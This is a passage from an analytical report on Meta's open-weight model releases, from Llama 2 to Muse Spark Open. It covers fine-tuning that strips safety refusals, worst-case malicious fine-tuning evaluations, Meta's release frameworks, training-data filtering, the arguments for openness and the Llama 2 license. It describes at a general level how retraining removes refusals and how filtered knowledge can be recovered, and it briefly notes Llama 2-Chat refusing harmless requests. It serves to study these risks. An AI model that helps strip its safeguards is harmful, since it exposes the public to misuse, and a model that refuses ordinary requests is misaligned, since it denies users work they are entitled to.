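The reply's success depends on the type of harm. Lermen and colleagues print answers from their retrained model that include advice on manipulating a partner who wants to leave and a fake newspaper article denying that smoking is dangerous. Writing these takes no expertise, and Llama 2 was fluent enough for both. For such tasks, refusal was the main obstacle inside the model, so removing it changed what a user could get. Building a biological weapon also takes knowledge, materials and practical skill, and a model that complies but lacks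 the knowledge adds little. Refusal rates don't show whether retrained models gave real help to wrongdoers in either case.

The reply also doesn't show that Meta's tests were adequate. If dangerous ability is what matters, Meta needed to measure it with the model's refusals removed. Its only published evidence on this is one passage about weapons, which gives no methods or results. The reply does give a reason to think the release may have been safe, but that reason is Llama 2's general weakness, not Meta's safety evaluation.

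It also gets weaker as models improve. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a set of tests published by the research organization FAR.AI, directly measures the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them, which it calls the safety gap. It tested models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, on biology, chemistry and hacking. The gap widened as the models got larger, as one would expect, since larger models may have more dangerous knowledge for safeguards to hide. A developer that tests only the guarded version could therefore underestimate the dangers of a large model by more than those of a small one.

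### Closed models that customers can retrain

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model even though its weights are private. The customer uploads examples to an online service, and the company runs the training on its own machines. According to Lermen and colleagues, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and found that training on a tiny set of examples undid the model's safety training. Supporters of open release can fairly say that the critics' argument applies to these closed models too, because a test of only the original version is incomplete if customers can change the model.

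*Public Safety* is part of a report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It says that a company that controls access to its model can screen the data customers send for fine-tuning and mix in examples of safe behavior. The agency adds that these defenses do not reliably work once the weights are widely available. This is because the person doing the training then decides what data to use.

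NTIA notes that experiments on public weights help researchers find defenses against unknown attacks, but can also reveal ways to exploit closed models, because open and closed models can share properties. The safety of a closed model may therefore depend partly on what others publish.

The comparison shows that closed models share part of the problem. It does not show that the risks are equal or support the idea that testing the shipped version is enough. If anything, it means the critics' demand for tests of retrained versions applies to more companies.

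### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning test

A developer can answer the objection by retraining its own model as a capable attacker would, before releasing it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured how capable it had become.

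For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and, with web browsing available, rewarded the model for doing well on them. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, where a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on these as a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code in repeated steps.

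OpenAI's testing went further than the studies of Llama 2. Removing refusals gives a user access to what the model already knows, but OpenAI also tried to teach the model more and gave it tools. A test that only removed refusals would have missed anything a determined attacker could add.

The retrained gpt-oss still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. It may have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance their state of the art. Wallace and colleagues report that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

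The comparison with o3 concerns absolute danger. If even the retrained version falls short of a model below the threshold, it is probably below the threshold too. The comparison with other open-weight models concerns marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. An attacker who can already download an equally good model gains little from one more. But a developer that relied only on this second comparison could justify a long series of releases, each a little more dangerous than the last.

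OpenAI's result is still an estimate of the worst case, not a proof. It depends on the testers' effort and skill, and an attacker years later could have better training methods or pair the same weights with better tools. OpenAI also tested its own product. The study covers only two fields, so it does not measure the risk of fraud, harassment or propaganda. Even so, it addresses the critics' argument directly, because OpenAI based its conclusions about the release on a version without working safeguards. Meta published nothing comparable for Llama 2.

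Meta could have afforded to test retrained versions, given that it had already paid for months of red teaming. Removing the refusals would have been the cheapest part. A serious attempt to increase dangerous abilities would have cost far more and required specialists to write the tasks and judge the answers.

### Meta's later rules for releasing weights

In 2025 Meta published general rules for such decisions, the *Frontier AI Framework*, which it described as a first version that it expected to update. By April 2026 the company had replaced it with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and humans losing control of AI systems.

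Under the second version, Meta starts with disasters it wants to prevent, imagines how an AI model might cause each one, and tests whether the model could substantially contribute. A disaster counts only if it meets several conditions, including that nobody could already cause it in the same way with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. Meta then assigns the model a risk level based on a version of it without safeguards.

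| Risk level | Meaning | Consequence for release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios | Meta may release it |
| High | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to at least one scenario | Meta may release it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Further development alone could contribute, or release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk in the planned form of release | The same condition for release, and limits on further development |

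For closed models, Meta assumes attackers will try to trick the model with clever prompts. For open weights, and for closed models that customers can fine-tune, it also assumes attackers "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it commits to training the model further in the dangerous field to try to find the upper limit of what it could do. Critics had said that essentially this test was missing for Llama 2, and Meta now requires it.

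The rules for cybersecurity show how such a test leads to a decision. Meta gives the model simple capture-the-flag challenges and allows ten attempts at each. If *p* is the chance of solving a challenge in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

If the model scores below 75 percent on this measure in every category of challenge, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. For a single challenge, 75 percent corresponds to a *p* of about 13 percent, so a model that usually fails can still reach the threshold. A model that reaches 75 percent in any category is provisionally rated high, and Meta then runs harder tests, such as breaking into a network of several computers with standard defenses. For models with open weights, Meta commits to measuring these abilities both before and after fine-tuning.

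The framework also has a biology standard based on refusals. For example, Meta requires a model above the moderate level to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a test about biological weapons, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use a typical set of tricks. These figures make sense for a model on Meta's servers but would mean little for published weights, because a user could train the refusals away. Given the assumption that attackers can retrain a model, refusals should not qualify it for open release if its abilities put it at the high level.

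The framework leaves Meta much discretion. The company's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes the decision, and Meta may consider how much an attack would cost and whether attackers could get laboratories or materials. These factors are reasonable, but outsiders can examine Meta's judgments about them only if the company publishes its reasoning. Meta promises to do so in a preparedness report for each release, closed or open, and to update the report when a closed model becomes open.

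### What Meta reported about Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) contains three short paragraphs on safety. Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own considerations. It reports strong safeguards across the categories it measured and concludes that the model met the release thresholds in its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, a newer set of rules. It refers readers to the model card, the technical summary that accompanies the weights, for detailed results.

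The announcement does not mention any test of retrained versions, though Meta may have run one. The framework from earlier in the year would have required such a test, and Meta may have kept that requirement in the newer rules. But the announcement describes extra safety training, a kind of safeguard that Lermen's team and Volkov removed from earlier Meta models. Like the Llama 2 report in 2023, the announcement indicates that the model refuses well as shipped.

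Meta expected people to retrain the model and told developers that they could customize it with TorchTitan, a program for training large models. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), published the same day, describes two forms of further training that TorchTitan supports, one using example answers and the other using rewards. An 816-billion-parameter model needs far more memory than Llama 2 did, so most hobbyists can't retrain it. A company, a government or a well-funded criminal group still could, and any of them could share the result.

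Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon" but published the weights first. With a closed model, a company can release the report a few weeks late and still withdraw the model if outside experts find a serious error in the report. Experts can only comment after open weights are published, because nobody can reverse the release.

Earlier reports on the closed versions can't make up for the missing tests of retrained versions. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (April 2026), Meta judged the risks of the original Muse Spark acceptable for release in Meta AI, its own assistant, because of "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards". It credited the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training and protections in the surrounding system. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run them without those surrounding protections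 and can train the refusals away. Of the three measures, only the filtering affects what the model learned about these weapons.

Meta stated in April that it evaluates models before and after applying safeguards, and that it applies the same standards to open and closed releases. The results from before safeguards are more useful here because they approximate what a user would get by removing the safeguards. They still do not represent the worst case, since a user could then train the model in a dangerous subject.

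The difference between the two kinds of result now matters in practice for Meta. Two days before the release of Muse Spark Open, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta could not rule out its newer Muse Wonder models reaching the high level for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. If Meta published the weights of a model like that, the rating with safeguards would no longer describe what a hostile user could obtain.

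### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Since users can undo safety training, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by deleting material such as instructions for attacks from the training data. A model trained this way has less to reveal when someone removes its refusals. To restore the missing knowledge, a hostile user would have to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more effort than training it to stop refusing.

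Meta did not filter Llama 2's training data for dangerous knowledge. Filtering would have protected the base model as well as the chat model, whereas safety training on the chat model could not protect the base model.

Such filtering can be hard to judge. Suppose removing cyberattack material from a new model's training data lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90 to 80 percent, but the developer's previous model scored 30 percent.

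The filtering doubles the number of tasks the model fails, which could be considered a success. But it cancels only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, so the developer would still be publishing weights that are far better at hacking than its last ones. Filtering could easily have such a modest effect, because hacking draws on general skill at reading and writing code. A model that can analyze how a program works can often find a way to break it, even if its training data included few examples of attacks.

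Lermen and colleagues thought filtering might help somewhat but wouldn't solve the problem of dual-use abilities, which serve both good and harmful purposes. A company can delete a guide to making a particular poison without much loss, but it can't delete everything relevant to breaking into computers and still sell a good programming assistant. Defenders also need many of the same skills to find and fix flaws before attackers do.

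People may also be able to recover deleted knowledge. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, worked with several universities and safety organizations to study models trained on biological data, such as Evo 2, whose developers had filtered out data on dangerous pathogens. They found that harmful knowledge may persist in such models and that common techniques can recover it. These models process genetic sequences rather than ordinary language, so the result may not transfer fully to chatbots. Still, it is a reason not to treat deletion from the training data as proof that a model lacks the knowledge.

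Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model the missing information. A capable model can help apply a document it has never seen, so filtering may do little to hinder someone who already has a dangerous manual. It works best where the knowledge is specialized, hard to find and of little use for anything else, which is truer of some areas of biology than of hacking.

Researchers have looked for other protections that would still work after a model is released. Lermen and colleagues described proposals for "self-destructing" models that resist being adapted to new purposes, but were unsure whether the idea would work for a general language model, and the method takes a lot of computing. They knew of no technique that provably removes an unsafe ability without damaging the model.

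A developer can find out how well any safeguard lasts only by attacking it. In the hypothetical case, the score of 80 percent measures the model as the developer trained it. To learn how much of the missing 10 points a hostile user could recover, the developer would have to retrain the model on the kind of material it had removed and run the hacking test again.

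## The case for releasing the weights

Supporters of open release mostly concede that some people will misuse a model anyone can download. They argue that far more people will use it to find faults, build products and do research, and that leaving powerful AI to a handful of companies is also dangerous. Meta made this case in a short passage near the end of its technical report on Llama 2. Over the next three months, its chief executive, its chief AI scientist and many outsiders made their own versions of the argument.

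### Who supported the release

Meta published a three-sentence statement of support signed by about 100 people. They wrote that open innovation brings "visibility, scrutiny and trust" to AI, and that opening "today's Llama models" would let everyone benefit. The signers included professors at Berkeley, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon, the chief executives of Dropbox and Shopify, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, and leaders of digital-rights groups in Africa.

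Many of the signers had something to gain. Seven came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups. Executives from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm also signed, and people need chips like theirs to run a downloaded model. The signers' interest supports one part of the argument, since it suggests that firms other than Meta expected to make money from the weights, and it doesn't make the rest wrong. But the signers offered no evidence about safety.

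A broader group signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in October 2023. Its 1,821 signatories include the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales and the security expert Bruce Schneier. They admit that malicious people can abuse open models but argue that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They call the idea that only tight corporate control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

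The Mozilla statement does not endorse or mention Llama 2. Its signers say they disagree about how to manage and release open-source AI. Two signers worked at Meta, but another, Stefano Maffulli, was from the Open Source Initiative, which rejected Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source.

### Finding faults

Meta argues in its technical report that an open release draws on the "collective wisdom, diversity, and ingenuity" of everyone who works with AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Senate intelligence committee on 19 September 2023 that open models let more people test the technology and identify weaknesses, which an open community can then fix publicly (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*).

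Users complained that the Llama 2 chat model refused harmless requests, and Meta changed its recommended settings. Lyu and colleagues found that the model gave many more harmful answers when a request left out the usual chat markers, which is useful for any developer to know. Meta's 350 testers may have missed this, or Meta may have known and not reported it.

Outsiders can find faults in a closed model by prompting it, as people constantly did with ChatGPT, so the argument for publishing weights depends on what else they make possible. With the weights, a tester can change the model, run it thousands of times without asking permission, and keep using the same version after the developer has moved on. Someone looking for ways to misuse the model gets the same advantages.

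### Spreading power and skill

LeCun made the argument about power most bluntly. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" to capture the regulation of AI, and warned that a small number of companies would control the technology if they succeeded. Strict rules for releasing models would also hurt LeCun's employer, but people who distrust his motives can still share his worry. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had acknowledged the danger of concentration in their letter criticizing Meta over LLaMA.

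Mark Zuckerberg also argued for open models on grounds of national interest on 13 September 2023, at a closed-door AI forum that Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues hosted. He pointed out that the next best open model came from Abu Dhabi, and said it was better for American companies, which could work with their own government, to set the standard that the world would use (Zuckerberg, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*).

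LeCun went further and told the intelligence committee that open releases would let Americans improve AI faster than adversaries could obtain and build on it. This is hard to believe, because an adversary can download the weights on the same day as everyone else. Reports surfaced in 2024 that Chinese researchers had used Llama to create a model for military use (Hays, 2024, *The debate over open versus closed AI models is 'ridiculous'*). This objection doesn't apply to Zuckerberg's argument about standards, because a company can set a standard that its country's rivals also use.

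### Building without paying for training

Meta also says in its technical report that open release "consolidates costs", meaning that one company pays for the initial training and everyone else can skip it. At a rental price of two dollars per processor-hour, the 1.72 million hours used to train the 70-billion-parameter model would cost a small firm about 3.4 million dollars, before staff, data or failed attempts. Fine-tuning the finished model costs far less, so even a small law firm could adapt it to summarize contracts.

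Outsiders published thousands of modified versions within months, which is good evidence that people wanted access to the weights but weaker evidence for Meta's further claim that open release creates a level playing field. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, object that even the most open AI systems don't give people the means to build one from scratch, and developers make many of the important choices at that stage. Openness also doesn't make it cheaper to run a large model for many users. Most firms still have to rent computers from a few big companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, which both offered Llama 2.

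People who build on a free model also depend on its maker for the next one. Nobody can take away the copy they have, which is an advantage over renting access to a closed model. But that copy will fall behind newer models, and most of these users can't afford to train a successor.

### Safety research that used the weights

Researchers who can use a model only through a company's website see its answers. With the weights, they can also examine and alter the calculations behind those answers and retrain the model. Supporters of releasing weights argue that much safety research needs this access, and work on Llama 2 provides good examples.

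Lermen and colleagues needed the weights to show how cheaply safety training can be removed. Critics of Meta cite the result, but supporters of the release can cite it too, because outsiders exposed a serious weakness within months. Other developers could then take it into account, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on harmless material such as math problems tends to weaken its refusals. Lyu and colleagues found that the model kept more of its refusals if they left out the safety prompt during this fine-tuning and put it back when they used the model. An honest developer can do this with almost no extra work, but it does nothing to stop someone who wants the refusals gone.

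Lyu's team also experimented on the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so not all research of this kind needs public weights. A company could also give selected researchers deeper access without publishing the weights, as Meta tried to do with the first LLaMA. Supporters of release can answer that the company then chooses its own examiners, and that it can withdraw the model, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. The Llama 2 weights released in July 2023 have not changed, so anyone who has them can still use them to check these results.

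### The comparison with open-source software

Zuckerberg told the senators it was "generally accepted" that open-source software is safer, because more people can examine it, find problems and share the solutions. The comparison with open-source software was central to Meta's case, but it works less well for a language model than for conventional programs.

Suppose a program that runs websites has a flaw that lets strangers read customers' passwords. Someone studying the code notices the mistake and corrects a few lines, and the project publishes a new version with the correction, called a patch. Companies that run the program have good reason to install it, because the passwords at risk belong to their own customers. The flaw disappears from each machine as its owner updates.

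Flaws are harder to find in a language model than in ordinary software. A programmer can read code and work out what it will do, but nobody can do that with the 70 billion numbers in the largest Llama 2 model. Widder and colleagues similarly write that nobody can learn from code and documentation exactly how a model will perform in a given setting. Outsiders mostly have to try prompts and see what happens, as Meta's own testers did.

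The bigger difference is who installs the patch. With ordinary software, the person who needs protection usually controls the machine that needs the patch. Meta can publish a corrected model, and a responsible developer will probably switch to it, but a scammer who uses Llama 2 to write scam emails has no reason to replace a copy that works. Meta can't change that copy, and the people who receive the emails have nothing to update.

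Supporters have two answers to the objection that developers can't fix a model once its weights are released. Zuckerberg said in 2023 that Meta worked with cloud companies to add filters to the systems that "most people will actually use". These companies can update both the filters and the model, which makes this a good answer for accidents and casual misuse. Outsiders' discoveries also help developers make the next model safer, even if they can't repair the last one. Neither answer addresses deliberate misuse by a determined person who has the old weights.

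Zuckerberg gave a better answer three years later in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He argued that if only one person had an AI superhuman at hacking, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix security holes first. He added that defenders will have more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models. He said Hugging Face, for example, had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident.

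In this version of the argument, people patch the systems a model might attack, without changing the model. That avoids the main problem with the software comparison, because the owners of those systems want the patch. But they still have to install it before attackers act, and small organizations with old software often won't. In the same essay, Zuckerberg repeated the older argument that open systems are more secure partly because people can "easily upgrade" them. Easy upgrades help protect a bank's servers, but they don't stop someone who prefers an old version of a model from using it.

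The argument is weaker for biological weapons, since a software update can't protect people from a new disease. Zuckerberg wrote that this risk calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He proposed that governments control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster, and said Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples appear. But a company can't recall weights it has already published, so it could only be more careful with later models.

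### Meta's commercial reasons

When Meta released Llama 2, it made its money from advertising, while OpenAI made much of its money by selling access to models. Giving away a good model therefore cost Meta little revenue and put pressure on a competitor's prices. Zuckerberg was fairly open about this, writing in a July 2024 essay that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business and that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system as its apps had depended on Apple's phones. He also called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) and argued that it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

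Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) see a familiar strategy in this. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they argue that large technology companies have long known how to profit from open projects. The company sets the standards, outside developers improve its tools for free, and their work strengthens its position. Widder and colleagues also accuse companies of using the language of openness to seek exemptions from regulation, including the European Union's AI Act. They take no position on whether openness in AI is good or bad in general, and they criticize both those who tell policymakers that open AI is good for innovation and democracy and those who call it a threat to safety.

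Meta's own statements fit much of this account. LeCun told senators that an open model could become an industry standard, much like the internet in 1992, and Zuckerberg wanted American companies to set that standard. They presented this as a benefit to the country, but it would also benefit the company whose model became the standard. Hays reported in December 2024 that Llama's accessibility had helped Meta catch up after ChatGPT's rise took it by surprise. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama gave Meta influence over other developers even as its rivals earned more by selling access.

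None of this proves that Meta's public reasons were insincere. In 2023, publishing the weights served both the company's interests and its stated principles, so the release of Llama 2 can't show which mattered more. The decisions Meta made after it began building models to compete directly with OpenAI's and Anthropic's are better evidence.

### What Meta did with its later models

At the end of 2024, Meta still presented openness as the only acceptable course. Manohar Paluri, one of its vice presidents, said at a conference that it was "ridiculous" to imagine enclosing AI and that progress would "only happen if we go the open route". Hays reported that Paluri, when asked about safety, talked about the benefits instead.

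The position softened within eight months. On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", AI beyond human ability that helps people pursue their own goals. He wrote that Meta should share the benefits as broadly as possible, but that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*, read this as a shift in policy. The letter was consistent with what Zuckerberg had told the senators in 2023, when he said that "we're not zealots about this" and that Meta would reconsider if its systems got close to superintelligence.

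Meta kept its next major model, Muse Spark, closed. Announced on 8 April 2026, it was the first model from the company's new Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the release as a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling reaction. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models later, and in his August essay he wrote that Meta could resume such releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". This suggests that the pause was related to rebuilding the company's AI work. An article in Jewish World Review gave a more commercial explanation, that Meta had begun to prioritize proprietary models it could charge people to use.

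Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta made it by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, here Muse Spark. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter model. Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2.

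The essay Zuckerberg published the same day runs to more than 6,000 words. Its main idea is that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win in court while in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He thought the most dangerous scenario was for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that critics derided the essay as fantastical.

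In 2023 and 2025, Zuckerberg treated the approach of superintelligence as a reason to be more careful about openness, but in 2026, when he expected people to have it within a few years, he treated it as a reason to spread AI as widely as possible. The essay mostly argues for wide access, though, which a company can provide through a free app without publishing any weights. Zuckerberg promised only to release "some" open models.

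Zuckerberg also announced a new requirement that Meta's board of directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Both the essay and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) called the board independent. But Zuckerberg noted that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", so it is unclear how far the board could resist him.

In September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The following month it unveiled Muse Wonder, its strongest model, but did not release its weights. A few days later, on 15 October, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, who had joined Meta to lead its AI work, said that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep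 offering good open alternatives (Kitson, citing Bloomberg). Wang had signed the 2023 statement of support as head of Scale AI, though it covered only the Llama models of the time.

Meta defended opening the weaker model on familiar grounds, writing that people should have the freedom to run advanced models "wherever, including at home", and that open releases help safety work advance across the field. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 816 gigabytes, so running the model at home takes two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Few households own such equipment, which supports Widder and colleagues' point about the cost of running large models, but a university department or a medium-sized company could afford it.

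Meta gave up less with this release than its size suggests. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, but weaker than two Chinese models that anyone could already download. He thought it was most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would put it behind both Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Releasing it also adds less risk because stronger open models already exist.

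European law may have been another incentive. Kitson noted that the AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, the kind of advantage Widder and colleagues had warned about. But the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, and Constantin pointed out that this excludes the most advanced models. It would therefore help a small model like Muse Glimmer more than Muse Spark Open.

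In 2023 Meta published the best language model it had announced. By October 2026 it was publishing good models and keeping its best one closed. This change is consistent with the Senate statements of Zuckerberg and LeCun, who both said that Meta would not open everything, but it contradicts Paluri's claim that openness was the only route to progress. Wang's two reasons were performance and security. If performance was the main one, Meta was protecting a commercial lead, as OpenAI and Google had done in 2023. If security was, Meta now agreed with its critics that some models are too dangerous to publish, and disagreed only about which ones.

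## What the license allows and forbids

Meta released Llama 2 free of charge under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023). The agreement has seven clauses, most of them about commercial matters such as ownership and liability, and incorporates a separate list of forbidden uses, the Acceptable Use Policy. The policy matters more to the safety dispute because it still applied, at least formally, after someone had retrained the model.

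### The main clauses

Clause 1 lets a licensee use, copy, distribute and modify Llama 2, and make new works from it, anywhere in the world for free. The license covers the weights, Meta's code for running and training the model, and the documentation. A company may sell a product built on Llama 2, whereas Meta had limited the first LLaMA to noncommercial research. Under clause 5, developers own their modifications, so a bank that fine-tunes the model on its own records doesn't have to share the result.

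Anyone who passes on the model, or something made from it, must include a copy of the agreement. Copies of the model itself also need a text file with Meta's copyright notice. A person accepts the agreement by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model.

A further condition, 1.b.v, bans licensees from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. Developers can train a model cheaply on the answers of a better one, and Meta didn't want competitors to do that. But the ban also hinders safety work, because developers of other models can't use Llama 2-Chat's careful refusals as examples in their own safety training.

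Clause 2 requires a company to get separate permission from Meta if its products and those of its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 2 came out. Meta released the model on 18 July 2023, so only June 2023 counts. Meta can refuse permission for any reason, and until it agrees, the company has no rights under the license, even for research.

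Few companies were that big. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) lists Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and quotes the analyst Ben Thompson, who added Snap, with 750 million users, and Telegram, with 800 million. Twitter was small enough to use the model freely. *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) adds TikTok and the Chinese app WeChat as likely targets. Rajesh Kandaswamy of the research firm Gartner told Robison that Meta seemed to want to stop large competitors from benefiting from its work. Meta declined to comment. Microsoft and Amazon offered Llama 2 to their own customers from the first day, so they presumably had Meta's permission.

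The clause on companies with 700 million users does not seem to be a safety measure. A company that large is more likely than a startup to have people who can test a model properly, and it has more to lose from a scandal.

Clauses 3 and 4 put most of the risk on the licensee. Meta provides the model "as is", does not promise that it is fit for any purpose, and excludes liability for lost profits and indirect damage. Under clause 5, the licensee must cover any claim brought against Meta over the licensee's use of the model, including the legal costs. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* had already asked developers to take responsibility for their own products.

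Clause 5 also discourages lawsuits over intellectual property. A licensee who sues anyone, claiming that Llama 2 or its output infringes the licensee's rights, loses the license on the day of filing. A novelist who uses Llama 2 and sues Meta for training it on her books would lose her right to use the model even if she won. A software company would also lose its license if it sued a startup over Llama 2 output that copied the company's code.

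Under clause 6, Meta may end the license of anyone who breaks any of its terms, and that person must then stop using the model and delete it. Meta reserved no right to end a license for other reasons, so it can't withdraw Llama 2 from a user who follows the terms, even if it regrets the release. Clause 7 puts the agreement under California law and sends any dispute to the California courts.

### The Acceptable Use Policy

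Hugging Face shows the Acceptable Use Policy below the text of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, on a page where people must give Meta their contact details before downloading the weights. The policy lists four groups of prohibited uses. Users promise not to use Llama 2 for any of them and not to "allow others" to do so.

| Group | Examples of forbidden uses |
| --- | --- |
| Breaking the law or violating other people's rights | Terrorism, child exploitation, human trafficking, harassment, discrimination in jobs or housing, unlicensed medical or legal practice, misuse of private data, malware |
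| Activities that risk death or injury | Military uses and warfare, nuclear industries, espionage, guns and illegal weapons, illegal drugs and controlled substances, operating critical infrastructure or heavy machinery, promoting self-harm or violence |
| Deceiving people | Fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation, fake reviews, passing off the model's output as human writing |
| Hiding dangers | Failing to tell users of a product about its known dangers |

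Most uses in the first group are already illegal nearly everywhere, and so is fraud. Meta's ban is unlikely to deter someone planning a terrorist attack, who is already ignoring much stronger prohibitions. The policy adds most where it restricts activities that are usually legal, such as working for an army, running a power station or presenting a chatbot's essay as human writing.

Some of the wording is open to dispute. The second group covers activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", and Meta lists military use as an example. An army hospital that schedules appointments with Llama 2 endangers nobody, but its use is still related to the military. Meta could argue that everything on the list is forbidden, and the hospital could argue that the examples only illustrate the general rule. The ban on creating malicious code is similarly unclear for security researchers who write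 attacks to test defenses. Meta made no exception for them, but it put the ban under a heading about violating the law or others' rights, and a researcher who attacks her own computer does neither.

The license incorporates the acceptable use policy by reference to a page on Meta's website, which Meta can edit. Neither document settles whether an edit binds users who accepted an earlier version.

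### How the terms apply to five users

A small startup that fine-tunes Llama 2 for a recipe app can charge for the app without paying Meta. If it puts the weights inside the app, it has to include the license agreement and the copyright notice. If it keeps the model on its own servers and sends customers only the answers, it probably doesn't have to, though Meta could argue that this also makes the model "available" to them. The startup must warn customers about dangers it knows of, such as a tendency to give unsafe canning instructions. If a customer falls ill and sues Meta, the startup has to cover the claim.

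A company with 800 million users in June 2023 needs Meta's permission to do any of this, even if only ten people would use its Llama 2 product, because the threshold includes users of all its products. It also includes affiliates' users, so a tiny subsidiary of such a company needs permission too. But clause 1 makes an exception for finished products, so if the company buys customer service software that contains Llama 2, the threshold doesn't apply to that software.

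A startup that had 5,000 users in June 2023 can keep using Llama 2 even if it passes 700 million years later, because later growth is irrelevant to clause 2. Few startups will grow that large. Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out to Robison that even ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million monthly users. The license is harder to apply when a giant company buys a startup. The startup could argue that it keeps its rights because it had no large affiliate on the release date, but the buyer would still need Meta's permission to put Llama 2 in its own products.

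Condition 1.b.v of the license forbids a laboratory from training a different language model on Llama 2's answers. The laboratory may use the same answers to train another version of Llama 2, or a spam filter that isn't a language model. If it posts the answers online and a stranger trains a different language model on them, the ban may not apply. The license defines the "Llama Materials" as the model and its documentation, not its output, so a stranger who has only copied the answers has arguably accepted no agreement with Meta.

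A company that runs a power grid cannot use Llama 2 to decide which lines to shut down in a storm, because that is operating critical infrastructure. It can probably use the model to summarize invoices. An assistant that reads inspection reports and recommends which transformer to repair first is a less clear case, and a cautious lawyer would advise against it. If the company also owns a nuclear plant, it has to be even more careful, because Meta's ban covers uses related to "nuclear industries" in general, not just the operation of reactors.

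### How far the license can prevent misuse

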